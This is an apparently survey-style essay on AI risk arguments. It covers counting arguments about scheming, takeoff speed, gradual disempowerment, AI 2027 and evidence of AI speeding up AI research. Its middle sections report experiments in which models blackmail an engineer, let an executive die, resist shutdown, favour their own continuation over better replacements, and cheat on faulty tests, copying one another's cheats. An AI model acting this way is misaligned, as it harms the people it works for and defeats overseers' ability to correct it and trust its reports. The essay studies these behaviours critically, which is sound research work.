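These theorems are formal versions of a wider kind of reasoning, the counting argument. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* describes it as starting from a space with many more Xs than Ys and concluding that an X is much more likely unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. In AI safety, the space usually contains possible goals, and very few of them are compatible with human survival.

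*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, February 2024) disputes one such argument from a report by Carlsmith. The argument concerns *scheming*, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power. It concludes that training is more likely to produce a schemer than a system that isn't scheming, because a schemer could have almost any final goal, while the other system's goal must fall within a much narrower range.

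Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning wrongly implies that ordinary neural networks will fail on new examples. For any set of training examples, there are far more ways to fit those examples and fail on new ones than to fit them and succeed. Suppose a network has learned to tell cats from dogs and then sees ten new photographs. Only one of the 1,024 ways to label them is completely right. If each were equally likely, the network would have about a 0.1% chance of labelling them all correctly, but well-trained networks do so routinely. Training strongly favours some solutions over others, so the number of solutions of each kind is a poor guide to which kind training will produce.

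Some readers answered that networks succeed on new examples partly because researchers spent years finding techniques that make this happen. Before those techniques existed, expecting failure would have been reasonable. Developers might be at that earlier stage with scheming today, except that a powerful schemer might not give them time to learn from their mistakes.

Researchers can also catch a network that fails on new photographs by testing it on some they held back from training, whereas a schemer would try to pass any test it recognised. That makes scheming harder to detect, but it isn't a reason to think training produces it. One reader who disagreed with parts of the essay still accepted that the strict version of the argument is very weak, because it treats all goals as equally likely. A looser version claims only that many different goals would lead to scheming, so we should take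 the possibility seriously unless we have good reason not to. The same reader thought this version was stronger but still weak evidence, since similar reasoning has failed elsewhere in deep learning. Carlsmith welcomed the criticism and called for more work on the theory, though he considers experiments the most promising source of evidence about scheming.

Counting possible outcomes can provide evidence, so "no evidence" is too strong as a verdict on counting in general. Counting works for Yudkowsky and Soares's lottery ticket because lottery operators design their machines to give every number the same chance. AI training isn't designed to give every goal the same chance. Developers push it towards some goals, and it may also favour others that nobody intended, such as running to the end of a level. A counting argument about AI therefore needs evidence of which goals training favours and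 how strongly. If that evidence showed that training usually produces dangerous goals, the prediction would rest on it, and the number of possible goals would add very little.

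## Do today's AI systems converge on the same behaviour?

Experiments on existing AI systems provide some evidence about which goals and habits training favours. To test instrumental convergence directly, researchers would give a system many different final goals in the same situation and check whether it used the same means each time. They might ask it to prove theorems in one run and manage a chain of shops in another, and let it find spare computers in both that it has no permission to use. They would also need runs in which extra computers don't help with the task. If the system takes the computers only when they are useful, it is choosing means to an end, as the theory predicts. If it takes them even when they don't help, the cause is probably something else, such as imitation of rogue AIs in fiction.

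The goal is the hardest part to control. Researchers can write one into a *prompt*, the text that a model receives before it responds, but the model may treat it as an instruction or a role rather than pursue it for its own sake. Most experiments so far therefore show what models do when told to pursue a goal.

### Why testing more models adds less than it seems

If models from six companies all misbehave in the same way, that is weaker evidence than six independent cases would be, because the companies use similar methods and much of the same text, so their models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both got a question wrong, they agreed on the wrong answer 42% of the time in one data set and 60% in another, roughly double the baseline or more. More accurate models agreed more often. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026)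 reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made in forecasting 568 yes-or-no questions, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some of that correlation may come from questions whose answers were in the training data.

The similarity extends to opinions. For *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models from six developers a questionnaire about human nature, morality and reality, and the models agreed on about half of the positions. The researchers warn that such models are "not independent draws".

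Correlation between models quickly reduces the value of testing more of them. If every pair of *n* models has a correlation of *r*, their average is only as informative as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent models. With a hypothetical correlation of 0.5, 16 models are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

The models have also learned from the same stories about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on varying amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, and extra documents about aligned AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. Models from rival companies could therefore misbehave in similar ways because of their shared training text, even if their goals give them no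 common reason to.

### Blackmail by models from several companies

The best-known experiment is Anthropic's test of 16 models from several developers, which Nolan described in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (2025). In the main scenario, a model with access to a fictional company's email learned that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. In a more extreme scenario, most models took actions that led to an executive's death when they faced replacement and the executive's plans conflicted with their goal. The goals were harmless in themselves, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness (FOX 29, *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report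 finds*).

Anthropic's researchers thought the consistency across developers pointed to a fundamental risk, but shared training weakens that inference. They also acknowledged forcing the models to choose between failure and harm, while real workplaces usually offer better options. Some models did much better in adapted versions of the test. Particle.news' *Anthropic's Study Finds Most Leading AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail* lists blackmail rates of 9% for OpenAI's o3, 1% for its o4-mini and 12% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

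A review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), rates the study as weak positive evidence of self-preservation. Role-play and instruction-following could also explain the results, and the models sometimes justified their choices by their value to the company rather than their own interests. That last point is a poor objection to instrumental convergence, though, because Omohundro's chess robot doesn't value its own existence either.

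Anthropic's later research supports a different explanation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) argue that Claude read the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and acted as it had learned to expect an AI in such a story to act. Its safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chat, which didn't prepare it for situations where it could act on its own. In a related test involving sabotage of cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

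Changing a name doesn't make sabotage more useful, so usefulness alone can't explain the first result. But imitation and reasoning about means can work together. A model might learn from fiction what kind of character it is, then competently work out what would help that character. A threat is just as harmful if the model got the idea from a novel. The explanation matters mainly for forecasting, because developers can change the stories a model learns from and fill gaps in safety training, whereas instrumental convergence is supposed to apply to almost any goal.

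### Talking apes and stubborn models

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped that his chimpanzee Nim would learn sign language. When he studied video recordings, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs.

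Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in the AI research, including a reliance on anecdotes and a lack of control conditions. In one experiment, the prompt told the model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and added, "Nothing else matters". A model that then acts unethically may just be following instructions. Summerfield and colleagues call for more rigorous experiments because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

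Experiments on shutdown have a similar problem. In one, models were working through a series of maths problems when they received an instruction to shut down. Some prevented the shutdown, even when researchers had explicitly told them to allow it. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) notes that critics think conflicting instructions, to finish the work and to shut down, may explain this better than a goal of staying on.

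### Benchmarks with better controls

Migliarini and colleagues designed a test that doesn't depend on a model's account of its motives. The model reads the test scores of two AI systems, one in use and one proposed as its replacement, and recommends which to use. The replacement always has the higher average. Each model answers once as the system in use and once as the replacement. The scores are the same in both cases, so if the model recommends keeping the old system in the first role and installing the new one in the second, its answer must depend on its role.

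Across 1,000 scenarios, this happened least often with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (3.5%) and most often with a version of Grok 4 Fast (77.7%). Thirteen of the 23 models exceeded 40%. The models were most inconsistent when the two systems' scores were close. They often cited switching costs that the scenario hadn't mentioned when they played the system in use, then dismissed the same costs when they played the replacement.

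Caution about new software doesn't fully explain this. When the models judged as outsiders, their verdicts generally matched those they gave as the replacement system. For the models with the highest rates, the verdicts they gave as the system in use matched their outsider verdicts much less often. However, an outsider has no side to defend, so this control can't distinguish self-preservation from advocacy, where a model argues for its assigned side as a lawyer would. A better control would have the model represent a company that sells a system other than the model itself. If it argued just as one-sidedly, self-preservation would explain little of the result.

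Instructions also made a large difference. In one version of the Chinese model Qwen3, the rate fell from 77% to 32% when the prompt told it to accept replacement. Telling it that it was being evaluated had almost no effect. In a version that reasons at length before answering, the same statement lowered the rate from 33% to 20%. That model might behave better when it knows it is being tested, but the drop could also be chance, because its baseline varied by about 15 points between runs.

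A low rate doesn't necessarily mean good judgement either. In a separate test with real products and their published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to let nearly any rival replace it, including some with worse scores.

InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that He and colleagues published in 2025, covers more of the behaviours that the theory predicts. Its 76 tasks test for signs of six of them, including avoiding shutdown, making copies and deceiving people. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) uses it to compare 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model, saved at different stages of training, with another AI model judging the responses. The share of responses showing such behaviour was 25% after the model had learned from example answers, rose to 46% early in reinforcement learning, and fell to 12% by the end. For a larger model from the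 same family, the share fell from 36% before reinforcement learning to 22% after.

So more reinforcement learning didn't steadily produce more of this behaviour. But the training rewarded correct answers to problems such as maths and coding exercises, which a model can solve without acquiring extra resources or avoiding shutdown. Training on long projects with real budgets might have a different effect.

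The wording of the tasks is another possible explanation, because 41 of the 76 prompts have an overtly harmful tone, including one with an instruction to include steps that people might not notice. But Alparslan and colleagues found that the difference between the early and final versions remained after they controlled for a measure of this tone. The exact rates are less reliable, because a second AI judge agreed with the first on 69% of responses on average, and on only 55% at the peak. The benchmark measures what a model writes about an imagined situation, which may differ from what it would do in a real one.

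### Where conversations between models end up

Some AI behaviour resembles an attractor state. In 2025 Anthropic let copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other with no set task. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that more than 90% of these conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to spiritual themes and symbols. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. One proposed explanation is that each copy replies slightly more warmly than the other did, so a small bias grows with every turn.

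Lopez-Sola and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven other models, running five 60-message conversations per model, each opening with "Hello!". Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B all reached the spiritual stage within the first half and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. The attractor therefore appears in models from several companies, but not consistently in every model from the same company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also judged which stage each conversation had reached, so the classification depends partly on one of the models under study.

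Ko and Geiping found less agreement between models when the conversations had a topic. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial issues and measured how similar the responses were. When a model debated a copy of itself, its responses started close to those of other models but moved towards an end region of their own. The same happened when the researchers removed the for-and-against roles and when they repeated some of the debates. A model can thus have an attractor that other models don't share. When different models debated each other, Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

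### Cheating that spreads

AI agents can also come to behave alike by copying one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Vaid reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about 80% of which used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that a correct program would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

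When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the team's shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid considers two possible explanations, that an accepted cheat suggests cheating is allowed or that it just shows agents how to do it. There is evidence for both. The sentence about acceptance was enough to make 30 of 68 agents cheat with no example to copy. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated.

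Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of the others. The habit mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem in the same networks.

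Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat. Anthropic's models may not do this in general, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

These results show *path dependence*, where the end state depends on early events or choices. After an honest agent posted a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat with no label, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. So two teams of identical agents could end up behaving very differently because of one early decision by an automatic checker. Copying also makes agreement within a group harder to interpret, since a hundred agents that cheat may all have copied the first.

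Something similar may have happened outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real case in which bad behaviour seems to have spread through a message board to a large group of agents. It is unclear how much the board influenced them, because the agents that found it were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

### Would more capable systems behave the same way?

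*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) argues that the tendency will remain a problem. It accepts that researchers deliberately removed acceptable ways out of their scenarios, but treats the resulting behaviour as a side effect of pursuing goals competently. On this view, the tendency is harmless in today's models mainly because they are too weak to act on it effectively. The OLMo results partly fit this view, since the larger model scored higher than the smaller one both before and after reinforcement learning. Existing experiments rarely offer a model a realistic chance of gaining great power, the situation in which Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be most informative.

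There is also evidence that greater ability needn't make models more self-preserving. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate in the experiment on replacement and Grok 4 Fast had the highest, yet they scored similarly on a test of difficult science questions, at 83% and 86%. Another model's rate fell from 70% to 38% when it reasoned for longer. Barnett and colleagues add that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, because OpenAI released each model, observed its problems and fixed them in later versions.

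The differences between models are strong evidence that training matters, and they count against the claim that any system as capable as today's will protect itself however its developers train it. It is less clear that developers can keep preventing such behaviour as systems improve. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios like those in the blackmail test brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations far from that training the model still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Developers could not safely recreate, for training, a situation in which a system is capable of taking over.

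Low rates will also become harder to interpret if models get better at recognising tests. Experiments that alter a model's training, for example by adding stories about well-behaved AIs, give researchers more control over the cause. But researchers still have to measure the effect with a test that the model might recognise.

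## Does it matter how fast AI takes off?

People have argued about takeoff speed for years. As Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts, the economist Robin Hanson expected an AI revolution to resemble the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improved many machines over decades, with no single moment when it happened. Yudkowsky expected that once researchers had built human-like AI, more computing power and the AI's own abilities would quickly make it superintelligent.

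He and Soares now argue that the outcome would be the same either way. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, they compare superintelligence to dragons that someone tries to enslave. They say it hardly matters whether the dragons grow up quickly or slowly, because once they are mature "they will all look at each other and nod and then roast you".

Their reason is that safety methods must work the first time an AI could defeat humanity. Until then, the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop engineers from changing its goals, but from then on it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only before that point, but they need the ideas to work after it, when a failure would leave nobody to learn from it. A slow takeoff gives engineers more time to prepare, but they still have only one attempt.

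### What extra time can fix

Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow-growing ones would be easier to make safe. They mainly object to the sharp line between before and after. Cars and planes became safer because engineers fixed what went wrong in each version, and they expect the same of AI as it passes through its intermediate stages. Microsoft is at a comparable stage, in that nobody could simply switch it off but it couldn't wipe out humanity. They also imagine parents genetically engineering cleverer children, generation after generation. The descendants could eventually defeat everyone else with ease, but people would have had many generations to notice problems.

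Both analogies assume a lot about motives. The dragons already want to roast their owners, and their upbringing doesn't change that. The enhanced humans would grow up in human families and would presumably share most human feelings.

Even if AI improves smoothly, there must be some first moment at which a system could win. Barnett and colleagues can still be right, provided the faults that would be fatal after that moment show up before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers release a corrected model every three months, and that each round of correction removes 30% of the remaining chance of a fatal fault. A six-month takeoff allows two rounds, which leave 0.7² = 49% of the original chance. A five-year takeoff allows twenty, which leave 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%. But if the fatal faults appear only after that moment, extra rounds before it don't reduce the risk, however long the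 takeoff lasts.

The truth could also be a mixture. If faults that stay hidden until the threshold account for a share *h* of the original chance, then *n* rounds leave a fraction *h* + (1 − *h*) × 0.7ⁿ of that chance.

| Share of the chance that stays hidden | Left after two rounds | Left after twenty rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 0.08% |
| 20% | 59% | 20% |
| 90% | 95% | 90% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

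Takeoff speed is irrelevant only in the last row of the table, and nearly irrelevant in the row above it. Yudkowsky and Soares can argue that fast and slow takeoffs end the same way only if most of the danger comes from faults that no earlier system would reveal.

They have reason to expect some faults of this kind. Like Bostrom's program for calculating pi, power-seeking systems might cooperate until they expect to win, and penalties for bad behaviour might only teach them to hide it.

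A gradual takeoff should still expose some of these systems. If thousands of them want power, a few will probably misjudge their chances and act too early, and developers could study the failures. Whether that is enough depends on two things the dragon comparison doesn't settle: how often systems make such mistakes, and whether developers find the cause or only suppress the behavior.

The number of useful rounds also matters more than the number of months. If AI made safety research ten times faster along with everything else, a takeoff ten times faster would allow just as many rounds. OpenAI expresses a similar hope in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated alignment researcher. But some corrections, such as passing a law or reaching an agreement between governments, happen at human speed. *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*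 therefore recommends doing some of the work in advance, for example by designing institutions and removing rules that would keep governments from using advanced AI on the problems it creates.

### Losing control without a takeover

Slow progress might also end badly even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could still permanently lose influence over their future.

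The argument starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create and pass on its ideas. This dependence gives ordinary people leverage, because workers can strike and a government struggles to govern without its people's cooperation.

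Then AI becomes better and cheaper than people at more and more of these roles. Companies and governments that replace people gain an advantage over those that don't, so replacement spreads and people lose leverage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state gets 70% of its revenue from wage taxes. A general strike would threaten most of its income. If automation cut that share to 5%, the state could ignore the strike.

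Changes in one part of society would speed up changes in the others. Companies could use money earned from AI to lobby for weaker rules, and AI-made media could persuade people to accept the result. Each step could be legal and popular at the time, but in the end the economy might stop providing for people, and they would have no way to make it do so.

In a reply to the paper, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that this could happen if developers found a cheap way to make each AI system do what its operators intend. People could then ask loyal, very capable AI advisers to warn them if they were losing influence and to plan how to keep it. This is a serious objection, because people would have to fail despite excellent help. But advice doesn't remove the incentives, just as drivers in a traffic jam may all know that fewer cars would solve the problem and still each have a reason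 to drive.

Another objection is that people would still own things. If machines did all the work, the income would go to the machines' owners, who could live well without a job. But this wouldn't help people who own very little. The owners would also rely on courts and governments to enforce their claims, and these are among the institutions that would no longer need people's cooperation.

The argument about correction applies here too. A process that takes decades gives people decades to notice it, but it also wears away their ability to correct it. Suppose the first round of correction again removes 30% of the remaining danger, but each later round is half as effective as the one before, so the second removes 15% and the third 7.5%. Twenty rounds then leave 51% of the danger, instead of the 0.08% left if every round removed 30%, and further rounds would make almost no difference. People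 would have to act early, while they still had the power to correct the process, and Kulveit and colleagues don't show that they would fail to.

### Is it the same outcome?

Gradual disempowerment and a sudden takeover lead to the same outcome only if that outcome is defined broadly. Both would disempower people, but Yudkowsky and Soares predict that a takeover would kill everyone, while people who gradually lost influence might live on for a long time. Someone who uses gradual disempowerment to support a forecast of *extinction* needs a further argument that AI-run institutions would eventually stop keeping people alive.

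Both routes require that AI can replace people at nearly everything important and that nobody stops its development or limits its use. A takeover also requires a misaligned system that seeks power and can get it. The gradual route also requires society to be unable to coordinate, but it could happen even if every system obeyed its owner.

Because of this difference, the gradual route adds some support to a forecast of disempowerment. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a takeover and, if there is none, a 20% chance of gradual disempowerment. The total chance of disempowerment is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 44%. If researchers solved alignment and completely removed the risk of a takeover, a 20% chance of disempowerment would remain. The chance of extinction might be barely above 30% with the takeover risk and close to zero without it.

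Gradual disempowerment needs years or decades, so it mainly raises the risk in slow takeoffs. But a slow takeoff also allows more time for correction, which lowers the risk. Takeoff speed would make no difference only if these two effects were about the same size, and there is no particular reason why they should be.

### AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a fast takeoff in detail, with two endings, which they call "race" and "slowdown". They wrote the race ending first, without aiming at any particular result, and then added the more hopeful slowdown ending, which starts from roughly the same premises.

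The two endings diverge when a leading AI company has to decide whether to keep using a system that its own researchers suspect of working against them. In the race ending, the company keeps using it, and the system's successor later wipes out humanity. In the slowdown ending, the company stops relying on it and trains new systems whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, although a small group holds enormous power. Both endings include superintelligence, and the slowdown delays it by only a few months. In the story, people survive because of how the company uses those months. The plot isn't evidence that this would work in reality, but it evidently reflects a belief that different paths to superintelligence can end differently.

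*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, appeared in the same month. They expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In November 2025 they published a joint statement with Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who helped write *AI 2027*. According to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, some of the group had met at a workshop that July to look for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none.

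The agreement depends on what they call *strong AGI*, meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides expected AI to remain a "normal" technology until strong AGI arrives, and thought its arrival within a decade would be anything but normal. Kapoor and Narayanan said their view would have failed in that case. Both sides expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, perhaps by 2027 or 2028, but said they wouldn't be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029.

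They also agreed on much of what to do. Alignment is unsolved, so nobody should rely on it as the only defence or give current systems control over critical matters such as nuclear weapons. Governments should build up their own expertise and watch for a secret burst of AI progress inside a company. People who disagree about where AI is heading can therefore support many of the same policies now.

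The two forecasts differ on how much automating AI research would speed up progress. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect progress to accelerate dramatically once AI does all of the research. Kapoor and Narayanan expect other limits to hold progress back, especially the need to learn from real-world use, and they expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

Partial automation may not reveal who is right. Suppose AI does half the work in a research project ten times faster than people do, while people do the rest at their usual speed. If the tasks have to be done one after another, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its original time, so it goes only about 1.8 times faster. If AI does 90% of the work, the project goes about 5.3 times faster, and if AI does all of it, ten times faster. The largest gains come from automating the last few tasks. But if 10% of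 the original time goes on something AI can't speed up, such as waiting for real-world data, even infinitely fast AI couldn't make the project more than ten times faster.

One of the shared forecasts has already failed. Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of new mathematical results from an internal model, many of them with formal proofs. A discovery that depended on experiments would be stronger evidence against the limits Kapoor and Narayanan have in mind, because mathematics needs no laboratory.

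### A halt or a transformed world

Another view is that only two futures are plausible. Either something halts AI development, or AI radically transforms the world. On this view, if progress continues at any speed, machines will eventually be able to do nearly everything people do, and a world with such machines could not stay much like the present one.

The claim is hard to dispute over a long enough period. Even Kapoor and Narayanan expect that AI could automate most cognitive tasks in the long run, though they think people would still have plenty to do, including controlling the AI. But over ten or twenty years, the gradual future they describe is a third possibility, so the claim needs a time limit before anyone can judge it.

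This argument is also easier to defend because both of its futures are broad. A treaty, a war or a technical barrier could each cause a halt, and a transformed world could be very prosperous or have no people in it. The argument gives us a good reason not to plan for 2100 as if it will look like today, but no reason to think that a transformed world would be a disaster.

### What the evidence showed in late 2026

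AI progress accelerated before there was much sign that AI was speeding up its own development. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

The best evidence about AI speeding up AI research comes from METR, an independent group that tests AI systems. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. They reviewed internal data on its models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, and that faster growth in computing power couldn't explain it. They tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about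 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica reports that the estimate varies between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR had no comparable company working without AI as a control. Anthropic was also allowed to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Still, METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This counts somewhat against Kapoor and Narayanan, though they would least expect real-world limits to appear in clearly defined tasks.

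OpenAI's figures also show rapid but uneven progress. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) gives the company's estimates of how often its agents completed research tasks without help. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to hand over. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running models.

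OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgement. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but told interviewers that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In September, OpenAI said that people still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue. It also said it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If the calculation about partial automation is roughly right, the speed-up could become much larger as AI takes over these remaining tasks.

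METR's findings changed the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) had found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported forecasts only slightly shorter than before.

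Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's figures that AI was progressing 1.7 times faster than its historical rate. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of this happening by November had been less than 4%. They now think that AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

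Lifland and colleagues support the new forecast with several methods, most of which give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. But the methods overlap. Some use METR's estimate directly, while others extend recent trends in Anthropic's data or in employees' reports of how much AI helps them. If METR overestimated the effect of AI, several of the forecasts would move later. The forecast also changed a lot in only three months, which is a reason for caution about the exact dates, though the evidence for a fast takeoff is much stronger than it was in the summer.

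These figures suggest that developers may have fewer rounds of correction than they expected, and some of those rounds may be harder to use, though none of the figures measures whether earlier systems will reveal the faults that would be fatal in later ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in their November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". METR's reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

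## Does competition leave only one way to develop AI?

If AI is speeding up its own development, people could respond by slowing it down or by building a different kind of AI. Barnett and colleagues think neither would change much in the end. In their essay on the inevitability of full automation, they argue that technologies depend on one another in an order nobody chose, that societies can't give up a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, and that AI that replaces workers will eventually outcompete AI that assists them.

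The claim about order is partly true. Nobody could have made a telescope before people learned to grind lenses. Barnett and colleagues also cite simultaneous inventions and similarities between isolated civilisations. Their recent example is GPT-4. They estimate that enough computing power to train such a model first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

But dependence rules out only some of the orders in which inventions could arrive. If two lines of technology each contain ten inventions, and each invention requires the one before it in its own line, the twenty inventions could still arrive in 184,756 different orders. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, points out that nobody has to make bigger arrows before making bigger shields. Defences against cyberattacks could likewise come before new methods of attack. Dependence alone therefore can't explain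 why humanity would follow one order rather than another, and Barnett and colleagues explain it by competition.

### When competition decides

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism of this kind, which he called military–economic adaptationism. It can produce a result that nobody wants, because groups that adopt whatever makes them richer or stronger in war tend to conquer or outgrow groups that don't, and some of the losers survive by copying the winners.

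Farming probably spread through competition. Assadi explains in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over land. Early farmers were also more malnourished and had more diseases. Over thousands of years, farming took over nearly the whole world, although most people would probably not have chosen it.

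Dafoe thought determinists and their critics could both be right, depending mainly on the scale they look at. Competition might determine what most of the world does over thousands of years and still leave a country free to choose for decades.

Competition also has this power only under certain conditions. Rivalry must be strong enough that falling behind would end a group's independence or existence. The advantage must be large, and visible soon enough for others to copy it or lose to it. And the rivals must have no agreement they can enforce.

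How far a country falls behind by refusing a technology depends greatly on the size of the advantage. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and one adopts a technology that raises its growth from 2% to 10% a year. After 30 years, the country that refused has about 9% of their combined output. If the technology raises growth only to 3%, the country that refused still has 43%. Even a very small share need not leave a country powerless. Assadi notes that North Korea's economy is about one-twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery it could fire at Seoul give it far more influence than its economy alone would.

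AI meets these conditions unevenly. The leading companies compete intensely, as do the United States and China, which have no enforceable agreement to limit their rivalry. People can see that AI is useful, but they find it harder to tell which kind will serve its users best in the long run, because the technology changes every few months. Assadi, citing Dafoe, argues that rapid change gives selection too little time to favour the institutions best suited to each level of technology. Competition could therefore force companies to adopt AI quickly but do little to determine how they control it. It could also force them to adopt something harmful if the benefits appear before the dangers.

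### Replacing workers or assisting them

Barnett and colleagues support their claim about replacement with the example of cleaning a room. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a company could build a thousand robots and clean a thousand rooms at once. The earlier calculation about partial automation also supports their claim, because the largest gains in speed came from automating the last few tasks.

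However, the cleaning example compares a robot with a person holding a tool but leaves out the option of having one person supervise a thousand robots. The supervisor would add little to the cost and might prevent expensive mistakes.

Drago thinks AI that assists people could stay competitive for a long time. Technologies tend to get cheaper as companies make more of them, and assistive AI has more potential customers than full automation. Suppose assistive AI costs twice as much as automation for the same result, and its cost falls by 20% whenever total production doubles. Three doublings would bring it roughly level with automation's current cost. But automation would get cheaper too, so the cost of assistive AI would have to fall faster.

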